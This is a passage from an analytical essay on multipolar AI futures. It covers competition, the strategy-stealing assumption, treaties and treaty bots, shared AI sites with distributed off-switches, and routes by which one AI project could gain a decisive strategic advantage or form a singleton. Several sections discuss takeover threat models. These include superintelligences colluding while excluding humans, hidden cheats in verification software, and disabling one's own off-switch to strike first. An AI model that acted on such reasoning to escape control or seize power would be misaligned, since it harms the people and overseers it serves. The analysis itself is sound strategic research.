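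The size of this loss depends on how much wealth each group starts with. If people and an AI with bad aims each start with half of the world's wealth, and people spend half of theirs on themselves while the AI saves everything, people are left with a third of what remains. If people start with 99%, they still have about 98%. Christiano regarded this as a one-time loss that doesn't change the basic dynamics. Wei Dai, commenting on the essay, called this too glib, because even a one-time loss could mean losing much of the universe's potential value.

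### How the assumption can fail

Dai doubted that people could steal every strategy, because human users make mistakes and some strategies are too subtle for them to follow. An AI that respects its user's wishes might therefore act on the user's mistakes, while a rival AI with no user to consult would not have this problem. Christiano replied that users need not direct the details. They could ask the AI to acquire influence that they can use later and to make sure they stay in control of it, and the AI could judge which resources are worth having as well as the rival could.

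Nobody has settled the technical question of whether that is possible. Christiano added another possible failure, in which people hand their resources to an AI with bad aims because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Alignment research would not prevent that if some people didn't use it.

The failures Carlsmith lists arise mostly from agents' values, and he means the list to apply even if making an AI do what its owner wants requires no extra resources. Good agents may have rules against lying or stealing that a paperclip maximiser lacks. They may also care about how the work gets done. If frightened digital minds turned out to be the most productive, an agent that cared about suffering could not use them without causing the suffering it wanted to avoid.

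Protecting biological humans is another possible handicap. Keeping them alive would take few resources after the takeoff. At a generous 10 kilowatts each, eight billion people would need about one part in five trillion of the Sun's output. But people are easy to hurt, and a rival with no humans to protect could release a plague, or threaten to, without fearing one in return. This seems most serious early on, while everyone still lives on one planet.

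Some agents may not mind whether their successors share their values, so they can skip checking. Suppose two lineages of minds start with one member each. The careless lineage doubles every 30 days, while the careful one spends an extra day on each round of copying to check that the copies still have the founder's aims. By the time the careless lineage could use up the Sun's output, at 78 doublings, the careful one has had fewer than 76 and has about 15% of the total instead of half. A small handicap therefore matters much more during exponential growth at home than during Shulman's long flight between galaxies. If checking took only a few minutes, the loss would be negligible, so the argument depends on how hard it is to make a trustworthy copy. Identical copies should be easy to trust, but new and more capable designs may not be.

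Carlsmith also mentions that some values may be easier to spread by persuasion, and that agents who think less may move faster. A group that spends ten years working out what it wants before launching probes may find that a less reflective group has already taken the nearest stars. The hasty group might even regret its choices if it ever thought about them. He also takes little comfort from the recent success of liberal democracies, because about a century of experience covers only a small sample of the political systems that could exist, and some that people would hate may be more competitive.

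He admits that his case is slightly unfair. To refute the strategy-stealing assumption, he can pick whichever rival does best against good values, and it would be astonishing if no possible rival could outcompete them. This doesn't show that such a rival will arise or be powerful enough to matter. One commenter thought it about 80% likely that whoever reaches resources first can hold them with little effort, and so estimated the expected loss to locust-like agents at roughly 20% of the future's value if nobody tried to stop them.

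Carlsmith also thinks people may underrate a world run by power maximisers. Its inhabitants would have to build spaceships and keep learning, and they would probably need to be superintelligent to beat one another. They might keep producing a changing variety of strategies, as an ecosystem does, instead of tiling space with one pattern. He is more doubtful about beauty, since missiles aren't especially beautiful, and about kindness to the weak. He suggests people might feel about such a future as they do about nature, which has good and bad sides. Still, because unrestrained competition could plausibly be very bad, he thinks the best futures would need some limits on it, even though whoever sets the limits could be dangerous.

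### Whether competition can produce good values

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, gave a more hopeful account of competition in a talk in December 2025. He began with plankton, which include a great many species, although a simple theory of selection might predict only one because they compete intensely for the same sunlight in a fairly uniform ocean. An organism has a limited energy budget and cannot be good at everything, and each new species creates opportunities for others. Competitors also benefit from specialising against a very common species, which reduces its lead. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection.

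Variety does not guarantee anything worth valuing, but Millidge argues that competition also produced human values. Groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't, so affection and friendship spread. Curiosity helps animals learn, and anger at cheats deters cheating. Traditions such as duty and justice then developed around these drives, and each generation learned from them how to work together. On this view, a society of competing AI systems might develop similar values because it would face similar problems.

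Millidge disagrees with the common idea that good things survive only where there is slack, meaning room to be inefficient without losing. He thinks that without competition values mostly drift at random, and that most random changes are for the worse. In Bostrom's account, by contrast, selection removes what people care about once the slack is gone. The two are discussing somewhat different values. Millidge's argument is strongest for honesty, loyalty and the punishment of cheats, which help groups win, and much weaker for pleasures such as spending a quiet afternoon with a novel.

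By his own account, cooperative values evolve only under certain conditions. The agents need roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them. They must meet repeatedly, remember who cheated, and gain something by dealing with each other. They must also be limited in how much they can calculate. "Do not steal" is a useful rule for someone who can't work out in advance which thefts would go unpunished. A mind that could do this reliably might have no use for the rule, and might cooperate only until betrayal served it better.

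AI systems could make some of these conditions easier to meet, since they might read each other's thoughts directly and never forget a betrayal. But AI systems and ordinary people do not seem to meet the condition of roughly equal power. Human societies with plenty of internal cooperation have often badly mistreated those who could not retaliate, and they still raise billions of animals in conditions that few people would accept for a friend. AI systems might similarly cooperate with each other without helping people. Millidge tentatively suggests bringing people into the society of minds, for instance through brain implants that let them communicate as fast as AI systems do. He also hopes that if most AI systems have values that overlap with human ones, they will band together against the exceptions.

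Millidge admits that he doesn't have good answers yet. He notes that minds able to read and merge with one another might keep joining together. Empires stopped growing partly because generals and tax collectors pursued their own interests, but an AI could send out copies of itself instead. The many competitors might then become a single mind, with nothing outside to keep it in check. Millidge thinks its values might still be broadly acceptable, because minds would have no reason to join unless it offered them something they cared about, but this assumes that they were free to refuse.

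## Treaties and strong defence as alternatives

Assadi thinks any of three things could stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination among several powers, or strong defence. The third premise, that treaties and strong defences may not be enough, is true if both could fail in the same world.

### The chance that everything fails

Assadi turns the three conditions into a chain of questions. Will there be a world government? If not, will several powers coordinate strongly? If they don't, will defence have a strong advantage? Anyone who can put a probability on each answer can multiply the three to get a minimum:

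P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination | no world government) × P(no strong defence | neither of the others)

The vertical bar means "given". For illustration, if there is a 60% chance of no world government, and each of the other two conditions has a 50% chance of being missing given that the earlier ones are missing, the minimum is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15. Bringing it below 1% without changing the first two figures would require about 97% confidence that defence will be strong.

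The result is a minimum because competition can still win when a condition holds. For example, a world government might not notice a harmful trend, or a treaty might ban the wrong things. If competition wins in one in ten of the worlds where at least one condition holds, the total rises from 15% to 23.5%.

The formula also depends on the assumption that an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions are missing. Assadi finds it difficult to see how else people could avoid one, but that isn't a proof. If people with good values could match every rival's strategy, as Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption holds, they might get much of what they wanted despite competition. Someone who gives that a one-in-three chance should lower the minimum to 10%.

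A note in the paper corrects the 15% figure for the possibility that humanity dies out, or uncontrolled AIs seize power, before competition has time to shape anything. If the chance of that is 20%, the figure falls to 0.15 × 0.8, or 12%.

Estimating the three chances separately and multiplying them would also be a mistake. Strong defence makes conquest harder, so a world without a world government is more likely than average to have strong defence. Suppose defence has a 50% chance of being strong, and the chance of no world government is 80% with strong defence and 40% with weak defence. The overall chance of no world government is still 60%, but defence is weak in only a third of those worlds. If the chance of coordination is the same in both cases, the minimum falls from 15% to 10%.

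### Fish and refrigerants

People have often solved coordination problems without a ruler. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected many examples, including a fishery at Alanya on the south coast of Turkey. About 100 people fished there from small boats, and by the early 1970s they were fighting over the best spots, sometimes violently. Ostrom (1990) describes the rules they worked out over more than a decade. Every September they listed the usable sites, spaced so that one net would not block the fish from the next, and drew lots for starting places. Each boat then moved one site east every day until January, when the fish reversed their migration, and one site west every day after that.

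The rotation made cheating easy to catch. Anyone with a good site for the day would arrive early and find any intruder, and the other fishers would side with the assigned fisher because they wanted the same protection on their own good days. Ostrom reports that the fishers dealt with the few violations at the local coffeehouse.

Assadi's claim that the system needed no outside power is true of the daily policing, but the fishers also deposited their signed list with the mayor and the local gendarme, and officials of their cooperative relied on a national law that gave cooperatives authority over local arrangements. According to SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery*, a case file by researchers at Arizona State University, the contract was not legally binding and the officials were unlikely to enforce it. Violators faced social sanctions and sometimes threats of violence. The researchers have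 found no later updates on the fishery, so the case doesn't show how long such a system can last.

The Turkish state also protected the fishers from one another. A fisher who wanted every site could not get them by killing the other ninety-nine, because the police would have intervened. Superintelligent powers would have no police above them, and one successful betrayal might win control of everything. They might also have much less time. Ostrom notes that some groups fail because outside changes come too quickly for them to adjust their rules. The people of Alanya needed a decade of trial and error, whereas a moderate takeoff would last months or years.

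The campaign against CFCs is a closer parallel because its members are states. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) recounts its history. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and all 198 parties now have obligations under it. Developing countries got a grace period, and in 1990 the parties set up a fund to pay their extra costs. The penalties are mild. The parties first suspended a member's trading rights in November 2025, when they stopped North Korea's trade in one class of controlled chemicals. Even so, according to UNEP's *Facts and figures on ozone protection*, the world has phased out 99% of ozone-depleting substances. UNEP expects that, if countries keep complying, the ozone layer will return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over the Antarctic.

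Some people violated the global ban on producing CFC-11. Emissions rose unexpectedly from 2013, years after the ban took effect, and scientists traced much of the rise to eastern China. Air measurements at stations in South Korea and Japan showed that the region's emissions had returned to their earlier level by 2019, after the Chinese government and industry acted. Early detection probably prevented a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

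The Montreal Protocol survived a serious breach that lasted about six years because the cheats gained only cheap chemicals and the damage was slow. A country that secretly built better weapons for six years during a takeoff might leave nobody able to object. The protocol is therefore only weak evidence that states could coordinate when a breach might put the cheat in charge.

### Tools for keeping promises

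New technology might make agreements easier to enforce. In one of the simplest schemes, each party hands over a large deposit in advance and loses it if it breaks the agreement. Jon Hovi and colleagues proposed this for environmental treaties, and Assadi suggests extending it to peace treaties.

In the first section's arms race, a power gains 1 point by arming while its neighbour refrains. If inspectors always catch cheats, a deposit worth slightly more than 1 point would deter it. If they catch only a fraction *q* of cheats, the deposit must exceed 1/*q* points. For example, if they catch one in four, it must exceed 4 points, which is as much as the winner of the arms race could get.

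Deposits could also help with the commitment problems that Fearon describes. In the earlier example of a region worth 100, B attacked because A was growing stronger and would later leave B with 19, while B could expect 30 from war. A could promise B the missing 11 and hand over a deposit of 15 as security. If A then broke the promise, it would save 11 but lose 15.

The weak point is who holds the deposit. A power that had just conquered everyone could take the money back, or would no longer need it. Assadi mentions that criminals already handle ransoms through escrow services that run on cryptography instead of a bank, and thinks these services might become robust enough for diplomacy. They might stop a conqueror from taking the money, but it would lose its value if the conqueror controlled everything it could buy. Deposits therefore suit agreements that a party would gain only a limited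 amount by breaking.

Zero-knowledge proofs are cryptographic methods of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The United States might want to prove that its nuclear forces could survive a surprise attack, but evidence good enough to convince a rival might also help the rival target those forces. Assadi thinks such proofs could conceivably let states release only the information that bargaining requires. The rival would still have to trust the records that go into the proof, because a valid proof could show that forty listed submarines are out of reach even if only ten of them exist.

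An AI could go further and show its code to its rival. Suppose each power in the arms race lets a program decide whether to arm. Each program reads the other and refrains only if it finds that the other will refrain in return. If A substitutes a program that arms, B's program detects the change and arms too, and A gets 1 point instead of 3. Neither side gains by cheating, and no higher authority has to impose a penalty.

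However, each side must know that the program it reads is the one that controls the weapons, and that no other program controls hidden weapons. The two programs must also be compatible. If each refrains from arming only when the other is an exact copy of itself, two peaceful programs that differ by a single line will both arm. Trivedi and colleagues note that most coordination problems have several stable outcomes, some much worse than others, and that a society may find a bad one difficult or impossible to leave.

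Rivals could also work together to build machines that enforce their treaty. Assadi credits Bostrom and Shulman with the idea of "treaty bots", robots that would enforce an agreement on their own. In a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China design a joint AI whose overriding purpose is to enforce the treaty between them, whatever orders it receives later.

Ostrom analysed a simpler version of this, in which herders share a meadow. They write their own contract and hire an enforcer to apply only the rules they have all accepted. Each herder signs only if the contract is better than no contract, even after paying the enforcer's fee. In the arms race, each power could pay a fee of up to 2 points and still do at least as well as if both armed. Ostrom warns that an enforcer may promise to act and then be unable to, which is a greater worry when the parties are superpowers.

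### A cheat in 66 lines

Rivals who build a treaty bot together have to trust its software, and a programming contest shows why that may be hard. Entrants in the Underhanded C Contest write innocent-looking programs in the language C that secretly do something malicious. The organisers worked on the 2015 contest with the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that tries to reduce the danger from weapons of mass destruction.

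Contestants had to write software for inspectors who check that a country is destroying real warheads. The program compares each object with a trusted reference and shows the inspectors only "yes" or "no", so that they learn no secrets. It had to seem to work in tests but contain a flaw that could make it accept a fake warhead as real.

The winner, the Swedish programmer Linus Åkesson, wrote a program 66 lines long (Åkesson 2016, *Faking Fissile Material*). It could change the number of bytes it analysed and so accept an object with very little fissile material as a warhead, which would let a country destroy fakes and keep its weapons. The contest's organiser, Scott Craver, called the code "completely innocent, simple, short and readable" (NTI, *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*).

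The contest rewards cheats that could pass an informal review, so it doesn't show that this one would have survived months of study by a hostile government's experts. But those experts would have had little guidance. NTI noted that inspectors could test hardware by choosing items at random or taking them apart, whereas nobody had agreed on how to develop trustworthy software for arms control. The AI policy researcher Lennart Heim told Assadi that the trick might have failed in a programming language that allows mathematical proofs of what a program does. Heim added that the parties might still misinterpret jointly written software, leaving some room for deception.

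A superintelligent treaty bot would probably be much harder to check than 66 lines of C. If it resembled today's systems, its behaviour would depend on a neural network, a huge array of numbers set by training rather than by hand, and a cheat might be spread across millions of those numbers. A simple enforcer, such as a lock that opens only if both sides turn a key, would be easier to check but also easier for a superintelligent signatory to outwit. Assadi also allows that future AIs might redesign themselves to be more transparent because this would help them make deals, even if opaque networks were more efficient.

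### Would the machines agree without us?

Some people think superintelligences will easily solve all these problems, because they would understand each other's code and could rewrite their own to make promises binding. If they could act as a single agent, as Yudkowsky expects, the third premise is false.

Treaties between superintelligences might not help people. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, Yudkowsky (2022) argues that humans could not take part in such agreements because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. He expects that if twenty superintelligences with different goals shared the world with humanity, they would cooperate with each other and not with us. They might all promise never to use a certain weapon against anyone able to verify the promise and make the same one, which would leave people unprotected. The European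 powers behaved somewhat like this in 1884 and 1885, when they met in Berlin to agree on rules for claiming African territory and invited no African governments.

One objection is that in a slow takeoff, AIs would develop under human laws and might keep them, as people usually keep laws that they could not easily replace. The reply is that AIs that became strong enough could negotiate new laws and drop the old ones. How much that matters depends on the AIs' goals. Yudkowsky has in mind AIs that don't share human aims. If each of the twenty AIs instead served some group of people, those people would be represented in the negotiations, but they would have to trust their AI because they couldn't check the treaty themselves.

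Assadi doubts both the premise and the conclusion. He points to the opacity of neural networks, and also thinks it is premature to be extremely confident that future technology will favour transparency over deception. For instance, better lie detectors might help leaders prove their resolve, but better forgeries might make every such proof useless.

The speed of AI systems could also make treaties harder to sustain. Trivedi and colleagues note that developers can update an AI system in days, whereas laws and customs take months or years to change. They argue that people resist or leave an arrangement they come to see as illegitimate, until it breaks down. A treaty that AIs negotiated over a weekend, with terms no parliament understood, could fail for this reason even if every AI complied with it.

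### Richer parties and shared aims

Agreement might also become easier because the parties' goals change. A rich neighbour is a more tempting target, but rich people value extra money less. Assadi cites the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who argues that the second effect is stronger.

For example, suppose each doubling of wealth adds 1 to a person's welfare, and bare subsistence and death both count as 0. A war offers a 60% chance of doubling one's wealth and a 40% chance of death. Someone at twice subsistence has a welfare of 1 and can expect 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from the war, so they fight. Someone at eight times subsistence has a welfare of 3 and can expect only 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, so they keep the peace.

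Assadi stresses that the result depends on human psychology. An agent that valued every extra star as much as the last one would fight at any level of wealth, because the war raises its expected holdings by 20%. Carlsmith's "locust-like" agents are like this.

Moral and political disagreements might shrink too. Much of the disagreement between socialists and conservatives may be about which policies work, and better social science could settle that. If there are moral facts that anyone can discover, people and machines might converge on them, as they have on much of physics. Even without such facts, careful reflection might lead most people to similar values. Assadi treats these as possibilities and doesn't rely on them. Agreement would also have to come before competition changed what everyone wanted.

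### Strong defence

Strong defence would remove the need for an agreement. Assadi gives the historical example of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean. For a long time farmers could not reach the most remote islands, and some Andamanese still live as hunter-gatherers. The sea protected them well until ships improved, so even a very good defence can fail when technology changes.

A defensive weapon doesn't necessarily give defenders the advantage. Assadi considers what would happen if it suddenly became easy to block nuclear missiles. If only one nuclear power could do it, that power might use its own missiles to conquer the world. If every country could, the one with the strongest conventional army might conquer it instead. The advantage depends on whether holding territory takes fewer resources than taking it once all the weapons on both sides are in use.

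Some writers hope that space will give defenders this advantage. An attacker would have to carry everything across light years, while the defender would have a whole star to draw on. But a one-kilogram projectile moving at 99% of the speed of light would hit with the energy of about 130 million tonnes of TNT, more than twice that of the largest bomb ever tested. If someone fired it from 10 light years away, the light from the launch would arrive only about 37 days before the projectile.

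Such weapons might wreck a planet without helping anyone take it. People spread across many small habitats might survive, and an attacker who wanted the star's resources would still have to land and defeat them. Defenders could therefore have the dominant position in holding territory, while attackers could still extort concessions by threatening destruction. A community that had to pay for protection or spend most of its income on hiding could not really ignore its competitors.

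The expansion of the universe will eventually provide a more reliable barrier by isolating groups of galaxies from one another, but not for tens of billions of years. The colonising wave in the earlier example, which moves at a third of the speed of light, would cross the Milky Way in about 300,000 years. Competition within the galaxy would then have tens of thousands of times as long to continue before the expansion protected anyone. Even then, the inhabitants of the Milky Way and Andromeda could go on fighting, because the two galaxies belong to the same group.

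Assadi is therefore unsure whether technology will ultimately favour defence. Even if it does, a community with unusual values may first have to compete as hard as everyone else, like Shulman's Eudaimonians, and people may not be willing to give up so much for the distant future.

Strong defence also makes treaties harder to enforce. If no attack on a well-prepared colony can succeed, nobody can stop it from mistreating its inhabitants or building a weapon that might one day overcome other colonies' defences. Assadi's second and third conditions can substitute for each other, but meeting one may make the other harder to meet.

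### Off-switches in many hands

A recent proposal for "multi-sovereign" deterrence is meant to keep several powers in place without relying on trust or impregnable borders. It would formalise mutual assured AI malfunction, in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects to deter any of them from seeking dominance. An international organisation would gather most of the world's advanced AI chips into a few monitored sites, develop safe systems there and give member states access for approved uses. Its model for reducing rivalry is the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany and four neighbours under a common authority soon after the Second World War.

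The organisation could punish a member by cutting off its access. The members could also restrain each other and the organisation, because a minority of them, perhaps 30%, could switch off a site remotely. The sites would be far from cities, so that as a last resort a state could destroy one with missiles without killing many people.

The size of the minority matters. With twenty equal members, any six could shut a site down, so a state that wanted to protect a dangerous project would need at least fifteen members, itself included, to hold back. With three equal members, any one could shut a site down, so each would have a veto over the others' AI and could threaten to use it in a dispute about something else, such as trade.

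The system would need reliable knowledge of where the chips are. This is easier because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. But better algorithms may let the same chips do roughly ten times as much each year. At that pace, a government that hid 1% of the chips could match today's leading systems within two years, although the official project would be further ahead by then. States have hidden large programmes before. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly ran a biological weapons programme with about 40,000 staff, and Western intelligence learned its true size only from defectors.

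The switches would also have to work. If one power disabled its own switch while the others' still worked, it would have the advantage of striking first, one of the dangers the system is meant to remove. The United States and China would both have to join before either was confident of winning. The European Coal and Steel Community took a little over two years to go from the first public proposal to working institutions, and a takeoff might not allow that long.

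To persuade reluctant states, other states would announce in advance what kinds of AI development they would treat as a threat, and respond with sanctions, then sabotage and eventually missile strikes on data centres. These threats might persuade the powers to negotiate, or they might start the war that the system is meant to prevent. The author is unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm. The proposal is best understood as a description of the demanding conditions that order among several powers might require.

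### When a treaty is a singleton

The stronger a treaty becomes, the more it resembles the singleton it is meant to avoid. Bostrom's two tests for a singleton give different results for the arrangements in this section.

| Arrangement | Can it defeat threats to itself? | Can it control the major features of the world? |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | No | No |
| Shared AI sites with off-switches in many hands | No, by design | Partly, through advanced computing |
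| Treaty bot that only stops attacks but is stronger than all its makers | Yes | Yes, though its rules forbid most uses of this power |
| Treaty bot that enforces joint decisions on every major question | Yes | Yes |

The third arrangement is the hardest to classify. A machine that can restrain several superintelligent powers at once could also rule them, and only its rules prevent this. Bostrom describes a very similar machine that enforces a few background laws, and he counts it as a singleton. The makers of the machine might still call the arrangement a treaty, because each signed it and none conquered the others.

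Advocates of treaties and advocates of a singleton could support the same machine under an arrangement like this. They would still disagree about its form, which matters because it determines who writes the rules, whether small countries have a say in them, and whether anyone can correct a mistake later. A treaty among equals is more likely to include several points of view than a regime imposed by one winner, though a treaty among three superpowers might serve the other 190 or so countries just as badly.

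The third premise is therefore strongest as a claim about treaties that members can break. Whether such treaties are good enough depends on how much a member gains by breaking one and how long the others have to respond. Members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may leave on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and its neighbours are still independent. A superintelligent power might be able to end its neighbours' independence within three months.

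## How a singleton could form

Bostrom expects a singleton to form eventually but does not commit to any one route. A singleton could result from a treaty negotiated over ten years or from a machine that disarms every army in a weekend. The route matters because it affects who ends up in charge and whether others have any say.

### A lead during the takeoff

One project could gain a decisive strategic advantage during the takeoff itself. For that, its capabilities would probably have to double in much less time than its lead over its rivals. Suppose two projects follow the same exponential path, the second starts *L* months after the first, and capabilities double every *d* months. The leader is then 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as its rival. With a six-month lead, this gives:

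| Capabilities double every | Doublings during the lead | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1 | 2 times |
| One month | 6 | 64 times |
| Two weeks | 13 | About 8,000 times |

A country with twice its neighbour's army can easily fail to conquer it, but one with 64 times the army would probably succeed. "Capability" here means roughly how much useful work a project's machines can do, which nobody can measure precisely.

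If both projects progress at the same rate, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's stays the same. The ratio falls if progress gets harder, because the follower still has easy gains ahead of it, and grows if progress speeds up. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compares the second case to two cyclists on a steep hill, whose gap widens once the leader starts down the other side. Suppose each project needs nine months to get from human level to the point where its AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, while its rival doesn't reach the turning point until month 15.

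The advantage a project needs depends on its starting budget. The discussion under Grace's *Superintelligence 7* included an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. That is a little over 13 doublings, or more than a year's lead if capabilities double monthly. A project that already spends $100 billion a year would need a hundredfold increase, or just under seven doublings.

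Diego Caleiro objected that a project needn't outproduce the world, since it could steal, or defeat a few important armies. Christiano replied that AI looks better suited to productive work than to war, and that a government would be more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm would be to rob the world and escape serious consequences. He thought a sudden change in what counts as valuable was a more realistic route to dominance. If the ability to do AI research went from a small part of the world's wealth to nearly all of it, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%. But the change would have to be fast and surprise everyone, which he thought was not too likely.

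The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein approach the same question, which they call the polarity problem, by comparing times instead of strengths. Suppose the leading AI needs 100 days to prepare an attack that would permanently disable its rival, the rival needs 50 days to prepare a defence, and the rival is 51 days behind. The defence will be ready on day 101, one day after the attack. In general, an AI prevails if its attack time is shorter than its rival's defence time plus the lag between them. If a shortage of resources made both preparations take 50% longer, the attack would be ready on day 150 and the defence on day 126, so both AIs would survive.

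The length of the takeoff does not affect this comparison, provided it is the same for both. That seems to conflict with Bostrom's emphasis on speed, but a fast takeoff could still matter if it produces a leader that needs less time to prepare an attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also give reasons to think defence often takes longer. If an attacker and a defender each have time to find one flaw in the defender's computers, they will probably find different ones, so the attack will succeed. A defender with enough resources to find and repair nearly every flaw would be much safer.

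Their simplest version has only two AIs, which cannot bargain and fight at most once, but it still helps show what someone's beliefs imply. Anyone who expects the lag to be months, and attack and defence to take days, should give a single winner a high probability, which is at least 92% in their example. Someone who expects the lag to be days and attacks to take months should reach nearly the opposite conclusion.

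A leader might also decline to use its advantage. Bostrom recalls that when only the United States had atomic bombs, some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, proposed that it use or threaten a nuclear first strike. Another proposal was to trade the monopoly for a strong United Nations with no vetoes and the only nuclear arsenal. The American government never carried out the first proposal, but in 1946 it offered a version of the second, the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control with no veto. The Soviet Union rejected it. One reader in Grace's discussion suggested that people would refuse a gamble with a 50% chance of world hegemony and a 50% chance of destruction, but that a machine trying to acquire as many galaxies as possible might accept it.

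### How close the race is

Historical leads have varied widely. Bostrom compares the two superpowers on six military and space technologies and finds that the second to succeed was 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months behind the first. The shortest lead was in human spaceflight and the longest in missiles with several independently aimed warheads. If capabilities doubled every six months, half of these leads would equal less than one doubling and the other half between six and ten.

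The leading AI laboratories are now very close in capability. Millidge notes that more people expected a single winner when OpenAI was clearly years ahead, and that more expect many powers now that competitors have caught up. He adds that the single-winner theory also predicts a close race, so the closeness alone doesn't show which view is right. The best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, come from Chinese laboratories and are some months behind the leaders.

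If capabilities doubled every four months, a six-month lead would make the leader only about three times as capable as its rival. But a threefold advantage in the right kind of research might matter more than it sounds.

Comparisons of released models can also miss a lead inside a laboratory, which might use unreleased AI to speed up its own research. If that cut its doubling time from four months to two while an equal rival's stayed at four, the laboratory would be ahead by a factor of eight after a year.

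Millidge leans towards expecting many powers, partly because self-improvement may be too slow for one project to pull far ahead of close competitors. Training a new model commonly takes three to six months, so a project six months ahead may complete only one or two rounds of improvement before its rival catches up. Each further gain in performance also takes a much larger increase in computing power than the last, and projects can buy chips and connect power stations no faster than ordinary industry allows. He acknowledges that an AI able to learn without retraining could improve much faster.

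The leader would then have to turn its advantage into control before its rivals caught up. Winning elections or cornering the market for talent would probably take years. Sabotaging a competitor's computers could take days, but in a close race the competitor would have AI systems nearly as good as the leader's to defend them. A laboratory's computer security therefore matters to the balance of power as well as to its own business.

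In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo drew a different conclusion from history, arguing that one project could still win even if progress were gradual. By a soft takeoff he meant something like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster, which would take one to ten years if the original took a century. A few months later he realised that one of his main arguments had an important flaw, and he corrected it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. His work is better evidence that a soft takeoff could produce a single winner than that it probably would.

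Rivals can also combine against a leader. Suppose the leader has a strength of 30 and four others have 25, 20, 15 and 10. The leader could beat any one of them, but not all four together, because their combined strength is 70. If its strength doubled every four months and theirs every six, it would overtake the coalition after about 15 months. If all five grew at the same rate, it would never overtake them. Millidge thinks such coalitions could keep a group of AI powers in balance for a long time, as they do in strategy games where several players gang up on whoever is winning.

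Real coalitions are less reliable. European states needed more than twenty years to defeat revolutionary and Napoleonic France, and Prussia, Austria and Russia each made a separate peace with it during that time. A leading AI project could also offer one member of a coalition a generous share to change sides, or hide its progress until it was too late to form a coalition.

Today's AI race is close, so a single winner seems less likely if progress continues at its present pace. This is much weaker evidence about a takeoff in which AI does most of the research, because a small difference in speed could then quickly become a large difference in power.

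### A later jump

Even if several powers survive the takeoff, one of them could still get ahead afterwards. Bostrom calls this a "second transition". For example, if emulated human brains came first, they might invent a self-improving AI far more capable than they were. A breakthrough in weapons or manufacturing could have the same effect.

A lead of a few days could be decisive if digital researchers worked much faster than people. At 10,000 times human speed, a three-day lead would equal about 82 years of human work. But spying would speed up as well, and if rivals could steal designs as quickly as the leader produced them, the lead would be worth very little. Whether a lead is decisive therefore depends on how sudden the leader's jump is compared with everything else happening at the time.

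Bostrom also suspects that a power would be more willing to use its advantage at this stage. Superintelligent advisers could explain exactly what it stood to gain. If its people were digital, they could keep backup copies in safe places, so losing nine tenths of the population to a retaliatory strike would be temporary. The threat of retaliation that prevented direct war between the superpowers during the Cold War might not deter such a power.

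A power might also settle for keeping its rivals out of space. Millidge points out that the power might have to maintain the ban for thousands or even millions of years, until its own colonies were too well established for latecomers to displace.

### Organisations made of copies

Human organisations rarely grow without limit, partly because their members have aims of their own. Suppose each manager supervises ten people and each layer of management wastes 10% of what the layers below it produce. An organisation of a thousand workers then keeps about 73% of its potential output, and one of a million keeps about 53%. The benefits of size have to be large to make up for that loss.

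Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that copies of the same digital mind could largely avoid coordination failures. Shulman defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. The group could save a copy of a worker at its most alert, run that copy for an hour, delete it and start again from the saved version. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times on short tasks. The group could also try different ways of teaching a skill on thousands of copies and keep only the copy that learned best.

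Copies would have unusually good reasons to trust each other. The group could test one version exhaustively, in staged situations and by inspecting its software, and then use only copies of that version. Deleting each copy after a short time would keep it from developing different loyalties. Few people today would volunteer for this, but Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers thought a person would survive if their body were destroyed and an identical one built elsewhere. Someone with that view might regard deletion as little worse than forgetting an evening.

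If competition had already driven wages down to the cost of running a mind, even a modest gain in productivity would let the superorganism outbid everyone else for computers. A country could ban superorganisms, but a neighbour that allowed them might outgrow it within months. The superorganism could also accept losses that no ordinary population would. In Shulman's example, either of two powers can destroy the other by striking first, but would lose 90% of its own people to retaliation. Self-interested people would regard that loss as a disaster, whereas a superorganism could replace its members as soon as it had rebuilt the computers.

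Bostrom extends the argument beyond emulations to any group whose members are all completely committed to the same goal. Creating such a group would require only a partial solution to the problem of controlling AI, because the goal could be almost anything. He sees a disadvantage in using copies of one mind, since they would share its talents and weaknesses. Training copies as accountants and engineers would give the group a range of skills, but a trick that fooled one copy might still fool them all.

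The superorganism route could also end with several superorganisms that grow until they meet and then hold each other in check, like the powers in the coalition example. All of them would have the advantages of loyalty, so the outcome would again depend on their relative speed. Shulman suggests that they could form joint inspection teams, with copies from every party watching for violations. Each copy would regularly return to a saved state so that it couldn't carry secrets home. He thinks that this arrangement, scaled up, could unite many superorganisms into a global singleton.

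Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, expect an enormous society of people and AI agents rather than a single supreme mind. They argue that intelligence has always grown through social organisation, as with language, writing and bureaucracy. They also found that some models trained to reason produce something like a debate between different viewpoints when working on hard problems, although nobody trained them to do so.

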